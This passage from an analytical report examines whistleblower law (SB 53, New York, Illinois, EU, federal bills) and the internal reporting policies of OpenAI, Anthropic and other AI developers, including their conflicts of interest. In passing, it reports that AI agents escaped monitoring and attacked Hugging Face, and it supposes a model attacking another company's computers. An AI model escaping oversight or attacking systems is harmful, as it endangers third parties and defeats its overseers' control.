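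SB 53 protects a covered employee's disclosure to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. This protection does not extend to disclosures to journalists or outside safety organisations, so it would probably not help Korbak if OpenAI fired him for what he told METR. The concerns that he and his colleagues raised with OpenAI's leaders are more likely to qualify, provided they amounted to a warning of catastrophic risk.

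Under SB 53, a developer also cannot use a contract to stop covered employees from making these disclosures. A new exit agreement like OpenAI's old one could not lawfully prevent them from going to the Attorney General, but the law would not give them a right to criticise the company in the press.

### The internal channel and the remedies

SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* requires employees to act in good faith when they use it. But to win a retaliation case, a covered employee needs "reasonable cause" to believe there was a danger or a breach. Someone with an honest but poorly founded fear could therefore use the channel and still have no protection if the company identified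 them.

The developer must update the reporter every month on the investigation and any action it has taken. To do this for an anonymous reporter, it needs a system for exchanging messages without revealing the reporter's name. AIWI found no commitment to monthly updates in OpenAI's published policy, although the company may provide them in practice.

Officers and directors must receive the disclosures and the company's responses at least once a quarter. If a report alleges wrongdoing by one of them, the requirement does not apply to that person, as Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains. This exception depends on the reporter knowing whom to accuse. If an employee reports a missing safety test without knowing that the chief executive cancelled it, the chief executive can still receive the report. Quarterly updates may also be too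 slow, since a developer could release a model before its directors learn of an objection.

Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes workplace notices and annual written notices that employees must acknowledge.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court for an early order to stop it, and recover legal fees if the case succeeds. The employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. In a dispute like those at OpenAI, if a court found that a protected report had contributed to a dismissal, a company that accused the employee of breaking a rule on confidential information would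 have to prove that it would have fired the employee for that alone.

In cases under section 1102.5, California presumes retaliation if the employer acts against the employee within 90 days of the report, although the employer can rebut this. The civil penalty is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large AI developer. Ganz and Koch recommend fines proportional to revenue and criminal penalties for managers who retaliate.

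No retaliation case under SB 53 appears to be public yet. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026, but the heading of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

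According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If that report is accurate, the warnings did reach executives, but protection from retaliation cannot make executives act on them.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

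New York and Illinois both have laws that cover more than reports of illegal conduct, and neither state requires 50 victims. Bullock and Arnold quote Illinois's Whistleblower Act, which covers a good-faith belief that an activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Sayidali and colleagues incorrectly describe New York as the only state whose law goes beyond illegal conduct.

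| Law | Covers a danger that breaks no law? | Covers a purely internal report? |
|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act | No | No |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | No | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Yes, if catastrophic and the reporter is a covered employee | Yes |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Yes | Yes |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Rarely | Yes |

As written, the law gives an ordinary engineer with a worrying but lawful test result more protection in New York than in San Francisco, where many of the leading developers have their main offices. However, a New York employee who reports to a public body must usually have made a good-faith effort to tell the employer first, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger or likely destruction of evidence.

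The European Union's Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of EU law in many fields. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, which requires the developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The directive's focus on breaches is therefore less limiting than it would be in most of the United States, where a failure to deal with a serious danger is less likely to be illegal. The directive also requires the recipient of a report to acknowledge it within seven days and normally to give feedback within three months.

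Staff can also report to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Office opened a dedicated whistleblowing channel in November 2025, before the directive covered AI Act reports. Ganz and Koch, who advised on the channel, call it the first of its kind in the world.

### Proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report breaches of federal AI law, security flaws that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. It would cover both internal and external reports and stop companies from using employment contracts to force disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the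 annual defence bill.

Grassley tried to pass the act in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. The act was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Congress could also weaken the existing protection. The Great American AI Act, a draft that two House members released in June 2026, includes whistleblower protections but would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build AI models. The two members split the draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules for the largest models in the FRONTIER Act. The office of Lori Trahan, one of the two, said that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US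 Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since begun rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which probably improves the chances of this narrower version.

Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, objects that the bill would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part that overrides state law.

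A federal bill could weaken SB 53's employment clauses without changing them. If Congress overrode the duty to follow a published safety framework, violating the framework would no longer violate SB 53. Covered employees could still report catastrophic risks, but other staff would lose their clearest basis for protection.

### Whether to see a lawyer first

AIWI advises staff to consult an independent lawyer before they raise a high-stakes concern internally. It also quotes the National Whistleblower Center, which says insiders should generally avoid internal channels, especially if company lawyers handle the reports, because those lawyers must act in the company's interest. OpenAI, by contrast, wants staff to discuss most safety concerns inside the company first, though its policy also explains their right to report externally.

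A Justice Department pilot programme pays people for information about certain crimes, but only if the government doesn't already have it. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, warns that this encourages employees to go to the department without telling their employer. A company can still earn lenient treatment if it reports the matter itself within 120 days of the internal complaint. Debevoise advises companies to investigate quickly, protect the reporter's identity and explain their decisions, which would also help employees. The programme offers little to someone whose concern doesn't involve a crime.

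AIWI limits its advice to high-stakes concerns, and the advice would be excessive for most internal reports. A researcher who finds a strange test result should tell the team that day. If researchers needed a lawyer for every irregularity, they would report very few.

Getting legal advice before reporting internally makes more sense for someone who is about to accuse an executive or who could lose a visa or a large amount of equity. A lawyer can tell them whether they are a covered employee and which recipients the law recognises, and can help them write up the concern in terms that a statute covers, such as a specific breach of the safety framework. The employee can then take the concern to the company.

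Getting legal advice first conflicts with reporting promptly mainly in an emergency. If a model is attacking another company's computers, even a day spent looking for a lawyer could be too long. The employee should report it immediately to someone who can shut the model down, keep a lawful record of what they said and when, and get legal advice afterwards.

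## Reporting channels and what happens to a report

The channel an employee chooses for an internal report affects who reads it and how soon. OpenAI first published its reporting policy in October 2024, and Anthropic published a narrower one in December 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have released only fragments of theirs. Outsiders can therefore trace how a report is supposed to be handled, from start to finish, at only two of these five companies.

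### A misconduct report at OpenAI

OpenAI treats misuse of user data as misconduct. Under its January 2026 policy, an engineer who notices that a colleague has been reading customers' conversations for no work reason can report it to a manager, Compliance, HR, Legal or the company's security investigators. Some offices outside the United States also have a grievance committee.

The engineer can also use the Integrity Line, a hotline that takes anonymous reports, spoken or written. It opened in April 2024 and runs around the clock, according to OpenAI (2026). The company says it cannot see metadata that would identify someone who reports anonymously, and it sends any follow-up questions through the hotline. These measures protect anonymity less if only two people could have seen what the report describes.

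OpenAI asks contract workers to report to their own employer first, unless the matter involves an OpenAI employee or is an emergency. The employer then passes the report on "as appropriate". If one contractor sees another mishandling user data, for example, the report goes to their employer before anyone at OpenAI hears of it.

Once OpenAI has the report, it follows these steps:

| Step | What OpenAI does | Time limit |
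|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Confirms that it has the report | Aims for 2 business days |
| Assign | Checks for conflicts of interest and chooses a team | None |
| Find facts | Gathers documents and interviews people | None |
| Analyse | Tries to determine whether someone broke a law or policy | None |
| Agree an outcome | Investigator settles the result and any discipline with a manager | None |
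| Update | Tells the reporter how things stand | 30 days after the report, barring unusual circumstances |
| Check | May ask the reporter about retaliation | 30–45 days after closing, for some cases |

In the engineer's case, Compliance or one of the security teams would probably lead the investigation. If the allegation is serious enough, OpenAI may also notify its board's Audit Committee. The investigator establishes what happened but does not set the penalty alone, since the policy calls for "alignment" with the appropriate manager.

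The 30-day limit is for giving an update, not for reaching a result, so an investigation could take six months without OpenAI breaking its promise.

The final check, a call after the case closes, gives the engineer limited protection. OpenAI offers it for "certain types of concerns", and its examples are retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace. The engineer reported none of these, so may never get a call, even though colleagues can become hostile to anyone who reports a coworker. The call may also come too early to catch retaliation. If the case closed on 31 March, the call would come between 30 April and 15 May, months before a vindictive performance review in December. The engineer could still complain about the review, but would have to start the process again.

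### A safety concern at OpenAI

If a researcher thinks a model is about to launch with a weak safeguard, OpenAI prefers that they first raise the concern with the people working on the launch, but they can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any point.

If Compliance and its subject experts are not satisfied that the right people are making an informed decision, they can take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, and Compliance chooses which. The policy gives the researcher no way to send the concern directly to the committee, or to appeal if Compliance decides that no escalation is needed.

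OpenAI's policy sets out time limits in its section on misconduct but does not repeat them for safety concerns. OpenAI promises to say when the review of a safety concern has ended, but gives no deadline for completing it. The policy also does not provide for holding a launch while a review is open, so a concern raised a week before release could still be with Compliance when customers get the model.

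This seems backwards. A company can discipline someone months after the event, but it cannot easily take back a model that millions of people have already used. Compliance may well move quickly when a danger is urgent, and a fixed deadline could produce hurried answers to hard technical questions. Even so, OpenAI could require whoever approves a launch to first see a list of unresolved safety concerns about that model, which would put no time pressure on the reviewers.

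### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's policy, as revised in February 2026, an employee can begin by asking informally whether something would be a violation, and the question does not trigger an investigation. An employee might do this, for example, if they suspected that someone had altered a Risk Report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved it.

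An informal route suits people who doubt their own judgement. But if the person who answers wrongly says there is no problem, the matter may stop there, and the people who would have investigated a formal report will not know that anyone asked.

Anthropic employees can make a formal report by email or through an anonymous hotline. The hotline runs on software from NAVEX, a compliance company, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). In an earlier version of the system, each reporter received a random password for logging back in to answer questions and add documents. They could do this from a personal device, or after leaving the company.

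Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer unless the employee chooses another recipient. Anthropic commits to including at least one executive who does not report to that officer among the choices. It also commits to investigating promptly, though the policy sets no deadline, and to correcting any problems it confirms and keeping a record of both the report and the findings.

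Anthropic's board gets a quarterly update on all reports, whether or not investigators found anything. If investigators confirm a breach that involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

The two companies alert their directors at different stages. OpenAI says it "may" notify its Audit Committee of a serious allegation before it is proven, but doesn't commit to doing so. Anthropic must notify its board, but the prompt notice comes after the investigation. If the investigation is slow, a report that arrives just after a quarterly update could take about three months to reach the directors.

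Anthropic's quarterly rule seems the more useful of the two because it covers rejected reports, so an executive who wrongly dismisses a concern still has to mention it to the board. California now requires something similar of large developers, so OpenAI may do the same without having written it into its policy.

Anthropic has also promised to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The reviewer could compare the hotline's records with what the board received. Because the review covers only procedure, it would not establish whether investigators had reached the right answer.

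Both reporting policies appear unchanged since early 2026. OpenAI's website still carried the January version in July. As of late May, Anthropic's public change log listed no revision of the reporting policy after the one posted on 24 March.

### What Anthropic's published policy leaves out

Anthropic's policy applies only to suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Separate policies cover reports of fraud, harassment and other illegal conduct, and Anthropic had not published them when AIWI wrote about them in December 2025. Outsiders can therefore judge only a small part of Anthropic's reporting system.

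Another, less obvious gap is that Anthropic's two safety documents only partly overlap. Anthropic uses the Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties under SB 53 and treats the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, for instance, while the policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research.

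Someone who found that Anthropic had skipped a required cybersecurity test might therefore have discovered a breach of the framework that the law enforces, but not of the one named in the reporting policy. Anthropic may accept reports about both frameworks through the same hotline, or it may handle reports about the legally enforced one under a policy it has not released. This is unclear from its public documents, and an employee should not have to work it out alone.

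Anthropic describes three channels for safety concerns. An emergency alert system is for possible harmful uses of its services, so a reviewer who sees a customer planning an attack would use it. A general forum takes suggestions for improving safety. The anonymous hotline is for violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

An irregularity such as a model behaving strangely probably belongs in the forum, since no other channel fits and other researchers can help explain what happened. But if colleagues can see who posted, the forum will not suit a junior employee who is afraid of looking foolish, and the anonymous channel is meant for other kinds of reports.

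### What other developers make public

The fullest comparison of developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute sent questionnaires to nine developers, not including Microsoft, and collected evidence on them up to 3 June 2026. The table also draws on answers that companies gave the institute for the previous edition, in late 2025.

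| Company | What outsiders can see | How it treats concerns about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, with reporting channels and a ban on retaliation | Told the institute that unpublished policies cover breaches of its safety framework |
| Meta | Code of conduct, harassment policy and hotline page | Was still writing a procedure for framework breaches and catastrophic risks in mid-2026 |
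| xAI | No policy, only its answers from 2025 | Named only breaches of laws and regulations |
| Microsoft | Annual whistleblowing statistics | Has a route for concerns about misuse of its technology |

Google said that it had a public policy on internal reporting and pointed to its code of conduct. The institute counted Google as having none because the detailed rules are internal. The institute has the better argument, because an outsider who reads the code of conduct cannot find out what happens to a report.

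xAI's answers describe a thin system. It said that its compliance staff could investigate senior managers without asking permission, which is a real strength. But it allowed anonymous reports without specifying any technical protection for the reporter's identity, and protected external reports only if they went to a regulator. An engineer who saw the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 could not have been sure that the policy applied, because the change broke xAI's own rules and not obviously any law. xAI did not answer the 2026 questionnaire, so it may have improved the policy since.

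Under the procedure Meta was writing, staff could report anonymously, and reports would eventually go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta's treatment of a former employee may matter more to its staff than the procedure's wording. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, once a director of public policy at Facebook, published a critical memoir, Meta obtained an arbitration ruling that forbids her to promote it, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Her case concerned public criticism, not an internal report, but an employee deciding whether to trust Meta's hotline will probably have heard of it.

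Microsoft opened its misuse route after staff objected to military use of its cloud services. The route addresses a problem that the OpenAI and Anthropic procedures are poorly suited to. A military customer may be acting lawfully and within its contract, and the model may be working as intended, but employees may still believe that the company is helping to cause serious harm. An investigator would find no broken rule in such a case, so a report helps mainly if it leads someone with authority over the contract to reconsider it.

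Other developers are likely to face more of these concerns. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all relaxed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. An engineer at Google DeepMind has told a British employment tribunal that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account. A dedicated reporting channel would give staff a way to raise such concerns before protesting, though it would not make a company give up a contract it wants.

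### AIWI's assessment of OpenAI's policy

AIWI compared OpenAI's original three-page policy with Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems and the EU's Whistleblower Directive, and checked OpenAI's claims against the company's answers to the Future of Life Institute. Six specialists contributed to the analysis or reviewed it, including an employment lawyer and Wim Vandekerckhove, who led work on the international standard for whistleblowing systems. Two of the six came from the German organisation that hosts AIWI.

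AIWI sent its findings to OpenAI, which replied that it was already revising the policy. The revised policy, 13 pages long, came out in January 2026. AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. AIWI also called the new policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company.

AIWI called its assessment preliminary and did not say how many of the eight OpenAI had met in full and how many only partly. The revision had already begun, so the score does not establish that AIWI's advice caused the changes.

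The three critical improvements were a central role for the Compliance team, a separate category for AI safety concerns, and time limits for responding to people who make reports. The Compliance team's central role reduces the involvement of company lawyers. The time limits are less of an advance than AIWI suggests, because OpenAI states them only for misconduct.

Several of AIWI's remaining criticisms concern what the reporter can count on:

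- OpenAI promises to get a reporter's consent before revealing their identity only in the appendix for EU countries. Elsewhere it shares names with those who need to know.
- The company has not ruled out using attorney–client privilege to withhold records of an investigation, which could weaken an employee's case in a later lawsuit over retaliation.
- The policy does not explain how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives.

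AIWI accepts that OpenAI may have good arrangements for all of these that it has not written down, but points out that employees may not rely on a protection they cannot read about. AIWI also warned against taking its criticisms of OpenAI's first policy as a sign that OpenAI was behind its rivals. At the time, no other frontier developer had published a policy.

### The Future of Life Institute's scores

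The institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on each of 29 criteria, most of them taken from international standards and some added for AI. It sorted the criteria into five groups and averaged the scores in each group. The overall score is the average of the five group averages.

| Group | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, access and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
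| Protection of whistleblowers | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The other four companies, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, scored 0.5 or less.

Anthropic scored poorly on investigation mainly because it sets no deadlines for acknowledging a report or telling the reporter the outcome. OpenAI got full marks on both. It lost points on AI safety because the institute found no explicit protection for reporting AI risks to outside safety bodies, and little protection for reporting that the company had misled regulators or the public.

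The gaps between the top three are too small to mean much, and at least one of the scores behind them looks wrong. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 0 out of 10 for anonymous two-way communication, but OpenAI's policy states that the Integrity Line lets the company communicate with reporters while they remain anonymous. A score of 10 would have raised OpenAI's average for channels from about 8.4 to 9.6 and its overall score from 5.4 to 5.6, removing nearly all of Anthropic's lead.

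The institute and AIWI also disagree about whether OpenAI has a separate channel for reports that accuse senior executives. The institute gave OpenAI 10 out of 10 for having one, while AIWI listed the lack of a separate process among the policy's gaps. This may be because the institute also used OpenAI's answers to its questionnaire, whereas AIWI looked at what employees could read in the policy. The disagreement is more surprising because AIWI supported the institute's research on whistleblowing policies, which also means their assessments are not fully independent.

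A zero in the table can mean that a protection does not exist or that the company said nothing about it. This matters most for governance, where four of the five companies scored zero and Meta scored only for its training. It seems unlikely that Google, with well over 100,000 employees, has no system for storing reports securely. Scores based on questionnaires may instead be too high, because the institute has to assume that companies answer truthfully. Google's 5.6 depends heavily on answers that nobody outside the company can check.

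The scores can therefore distinguish companies that have described a reasonably complete system from those that have described almost nothing, but an employee can't use them to judge whether Anthropic, Google or OpenAI would handle a report best.

A separate panel of seven experts graded each company's overall governance, including its legal structure and record with past whistleblowers. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. These grades are further apart than the policy scores, which suggests that the panel gave considerable weight to factors other than the policies' wording.

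### Missing figures on reports and outcomes

Even a good policy doesn't show what matters most, which is how many reports arrive, how many lead to an investigation, what the company changes as a result, and how the reporters fare afterwards. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic regularly publishes this information, though companies in other industries do. The Future of Life Institute cites Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples of openness about internal whistleblowing, which can include publishing annual statistics.

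Among the specialist AI developers, Anthropic has come closest to disclosing how staff use its internal reporting system. AIWI notes that the company once informally shared some information about this as part of a review with METR. Anthropic has also committed to monitoring compliance with its reporting policy, but has not said what it measures.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of ways it had fallen short of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic found these lapses by reviewing its own compliance. It did not say whether any employee had already reported them, which would have helped show whether the hotline was working. If staff had known about the missing techniques and told nobody, the hotline was failing even though the company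 eventually found the problem.

Better figures would also help employees to judge the risk of reporting internally. AIWI cites two statistics about whistleblowers who went to the SEC. In 2021, 75% of those whose cases succeeded had first reported internally. Among documented retaliation cases, 95% involved people who had done so. If both figures described the same group of people, the relative risk would be:

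(0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 6.3

People who reported internally first would then be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the regulator. This is stronger evidence than the 90% figure discussed earlier because it partly accounts for how many people report internally. But the figures describe different groups, since the 75% covers only successful cases. People who go directly to the SEC can also report anonymously through a lawyer, so their employer may never learn who they are. The comparison makes a higher risk of retaliation for internal reporting plausible, but the size of the difference could easily be wrong.

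If AI developers did publish figures, they would be hard to interpret. Ten reports in a year could mean that staff saw ten problems and reported them all, or that they saw 200 and reported only ten because they didn't trust the hotline. The share of reports that are anonymous is a little more informative, because if it falls while the total holds steady, staff are probably becoming less afraid to give their names. An anonymous staff survey would also help. The Future of Life Institute's standard for good practice includes one in which at least 70% of employees agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

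Companies have one fair objection to publishing, which is that at a small developer with three reports in a year, even a brief description of each could reveal who made them. Annual totals in broad categories would avoid most of that risk, and the board could still see the details.

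## Conflicts of interest among those who receive reports

A report can reach the right office on time and still land with someone who would rather it were wrong. The person who receives it may have a conflict of interest for several reasons:

- They made the decision the report complains about, such as approving a release.
- They work for the person who made it.
- They defend the company in court, where the report could become evidence against it.
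- They own shares and would gain from a release.

Share ownership is the hardest of these conflicts to avoid, because AI developers pay much of their staff partly in shares. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. A thousandth of the company would have been worth about $1.5 billion, so a delayed release could cost a senior recipient of reports far more than an ordinary employee.

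A recipient can have a conflict, be perfectly honest and still dismiss reports that deserve a closer look. Let p be the probability that a complaint is right. Say that dropping a valid complaint does 10 units of harm and pursuing a mistaken one does 2. A neutral recipient should pursue the complaint when:

10p > 2(1 − p), or p > 17%

If the complaint is about the recipient's own decision, an inquiry also brings embarrassment, which might count for 5 units. The condition becomes:

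10p > 2(1 − p) + 5, or p > 58%

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a conflict of interest can affect decisions about uncertain complaints. Both recipients would pursue a complaint that was 90% likely to be right and drop one that was 5% likely to be right. They would disagree about any complaint between 17% and 58%, and many arguments about safety probably fall in that range because the evidence is rarely conclusive. A company that looked only at how an executive had dealt with plain breaches would not notice the conflict's effect.

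### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since the first version of its policy in 2023, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, the officer approves decisions to develop and deploy models, interprets the policy, and receives and handles reports that someone broke it. The officer and the chief executive together propose changes to the policy. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, was the officer in December 2025, according to AIWI.

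These duties can conflict even if everyone acts in good faith. An employee might believe that a model in internal use is far more dangerous than any Anthropic has publicly analysed, and that the company must therefore publish an analysis within 30 days. But the officer has already decided that the risks do not "significantly exceed" the earlier ones. If the employee reports a breach, the report goes by default to the same officer. The officer can answer that the employee has misread "significantly", and may well be right, but nobody else has checked that judgement.

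The officer's power to interpret the policy matters more than it used to. Under the original policy, as GovAI describes it, Anthropic had to pause if it could not put specified protections in place before a model reached the next level. Under the current one, the chief executive and the officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. It is much harder for an employee to show that two executives weighed risks and benefits badly than to show that the company missed a fixed requirement.

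There are still good reasons to send reports to the officer, who knows the policy better than almost anyone and has the authority to fix a problem quickly. Many reports will be about someone else's lapse, such as a team that skipped part of an evaluation, and the officer has every reason to want to hear about those. The arrangement fails mainly when a report concerns the officer's own judgement.

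Anthropic avoids this difficulty in another part of the same policy. The company must get an outside review if the public version of a Risk Report on a highly capable model leaves out too much. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that too much is missing, so the officer cannot block the review alone. Anthropic could likewise let any of the four order an investigation into a complaint.

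### Complaints about the officer

Anthropic has given several answers to the question of who should hear a complaint about the officer.

| Document | Who receives the complaint |
|---|---|
| Reporting procedure published in December 2025 | The President |
| Reporting procedure revised in February 2026 | Another senior leader |
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, February 2026 | At least one board member |
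| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | At least one board member |

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has the same wording of the board rule as version 3.4, so the rule dates from then at the latest. An earlier version of the reporting system already let employees who did not trust the officer go to the board, where Daniela Amodei dealt with their reports. She is also Anthropic's President, so reports sent to "the board" and to "the President" could have reached the same person.

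Anthropic describes the February procedure as aligned with version 3.0 of the policy, but the two match only if the senior leader who receives the complaint sits on the board or passes it to someone who does. Amodei would satisfy both documents, while an executive who is not a director would satisfy only the procedure. Anthropic had listed no newer procedure by late May, so the published procedure still seems to guarantee less than the policy. An employee whose complaint would go to a non-director could cite the policy and ask for a director.

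Daniela Amodei, a director who receives reports, is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. He and the officer jointly make the final decision on each Risk Report. A complaint that the officer approved a bad report is therefore usually also a complaint about her brother, so including her among the recipients does not make the process independent.

Anthropic is much stricter about external reviewers of its Risk Reports, who may not have a financial interest in the company or a family, romantic or household tie to anyone who works there. Hardly any executive could meet the financial requirement, so applying the whole rule inside the company would be unreasonable. But Anthropic could require that complaints about the officer go to a director who is neither an executive nor a relative of one.

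The board rule has other gaps. It requires that a director receive the report but does not stop the officer from receiving it too. It also applies only to reports about the officer's conduct. A researcher who reports that a model's safeguards are too weak has not accused anyone, even if the officer approved those safeguards, so the report will go to the officer unless the researcher thinks to choose someone else. SB 53's exception for accused officers has the same weakness.

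The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive. Employees can choose an executive who does not report to the officer, but that person may well report to the chief executive. The quarterly update to the board should eventually alert the directors to such a complaint. However, the policy does not specify who writes the update, and directors could easily overlook a one-line summary by someone with an interest in the matter.

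### OpenAI's legal team

OpenAI's first published policy listed Legal as one of four places to take a concern, alongside managers, HR and the Integrity Line (OpenAI, 2024). Emails to the general address for concerns went to Legal, as did questions about the policy. Transformer and AIWI objected that the same team would have to defend the company if a concern became a dispute.

A lawyer who investigates whether an executive hid a test result also creates evidence that someone could use against the company. That gives the lawyer a reason to keep the inquiry narrow and write little down. However, American professional rules generally require a company's lawyer who learns of a serious legal violation to report it to someone more senior, and to the board if necessary. These rules offer some protection when an executive has broken the law, though much less when a model is dangerous but lawful.

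Under the 2024 policy, OpenAI sent complaints about business or policy decisions, including product launches, to the teams responsible for the subject, which created another conflict of interest. An employee's complaint that a launch was reckless could therefore have gone to the people running the launch.

OpenAI (2026) put Compliance in charge of the Integrity Line and of reviewing concerns staff raise. AIWI counted this as a partial answer to its objection, which seems fair. Staff can still report misconduct to Legal, which OpenAI lists among the teams that handle possible violations. The policy describes Compliance as an "impartial function" only in its appendix for the European Union. It also does not state to whom Compliance reports, and if that is the company's top lawyer, the change is smaller than it appears.

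The new policy is also weaker than the old one in two ways. In 2024 OpenAI had a process for sending reports of certain categories of misconduct directly to the board's Audit Committee, but now it "may" notify the committee of serious allegations. The old policy also forbade staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report. The main text of the new one omits this ban and relies on the hotline's technology and the general rule against retaliation. An explicit ban would be most useful when the person accused is powerful enough to have others look for the reporter.

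### The conflict check and the manager

OpenAI confirms that there are no conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report to a team. This is a valuable step, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no equivalent. But OpenAI does not define a conflict or identify who checks for one, and the check comes before the manager has a say in the outcome.

An engineer at OpenAI might skip a required security review because their manager wants a feature finished by Friday. OpenAI picks an investigator with no ties to the team, who correctly finds that the engineer broke the rule. The investigator must then seek "alignment" on the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager", who could be the one who set the deadline. That manager might agree to a mild warning for the engineer without mentioning the deadline.

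OpenAI has reason to consult managers, who know the employee's record and have to carry out any discipline. A safer policy would let managers comment on the penalty but exclude them from the finding. OpenAI may already exclude managers who are involved, since "appropriate" could mean that, but the policy is not explicit.

The policy mentions no conflict check for AI safety concerns. Compliance staff review these concerns with subject experts, and the people who know most about a new model are usually those who built it. AIWI notes that it is unclear whether the experts come from inside or outside the company. The missing check matters more here than in a fraud case, where an investigator can compare invoices. Whether a safeguard is good enough is largely a matter of judgement, and a reviewer's stake in the launch can influence that judgement without anyone noticing.

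### Appeals and complaints about leaders

OpenAI's published policy provides no appeal and no separate process for complaints about senior leaders. An employee who believes a top executive overrode a safety test must report this to Compliance, which decides whether to inform the board's Safety and Security Committee.

OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it was well meant, soundly reasoned and properly debated. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible advice for everyday arguments, since a company can't reopen every decision. But people nearly always think their own decisions were soundly reasoned, so it would help to have someone else judge whether they were.

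Appeals could be limited to dismissed complaints because, as the calculation above shows, a conflict makes a recipient too quick to dismiss them. The person hearing the appeal could check whether the original recipient had a stake in the matter and gave reasons for the decision, without repeating the whole technical review.

A reported case at OpenAI suggests why such conflicts of interest matter. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes emails in which two employees told top executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible, and according to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

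The executives were responsible for the release schedule, and according to this account they gave it as their reason. Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, and executives are supposed to weigh delays against other risks. Still, the warnings needed to reach someone who was not responsible for the schedule.

After OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, they addressed an open letter to its board members, its Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies, according to Financial Express. The company answered publicly in a note from its research leaders, who manage the work the letter was about. The directors may have replied privately, but staff who read the exchange could not tell whether anyone independent had considered the letter.

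### Comparing the remedies

No remedy removes every conflict. The table sets out which kinds of conflict each one avoids.

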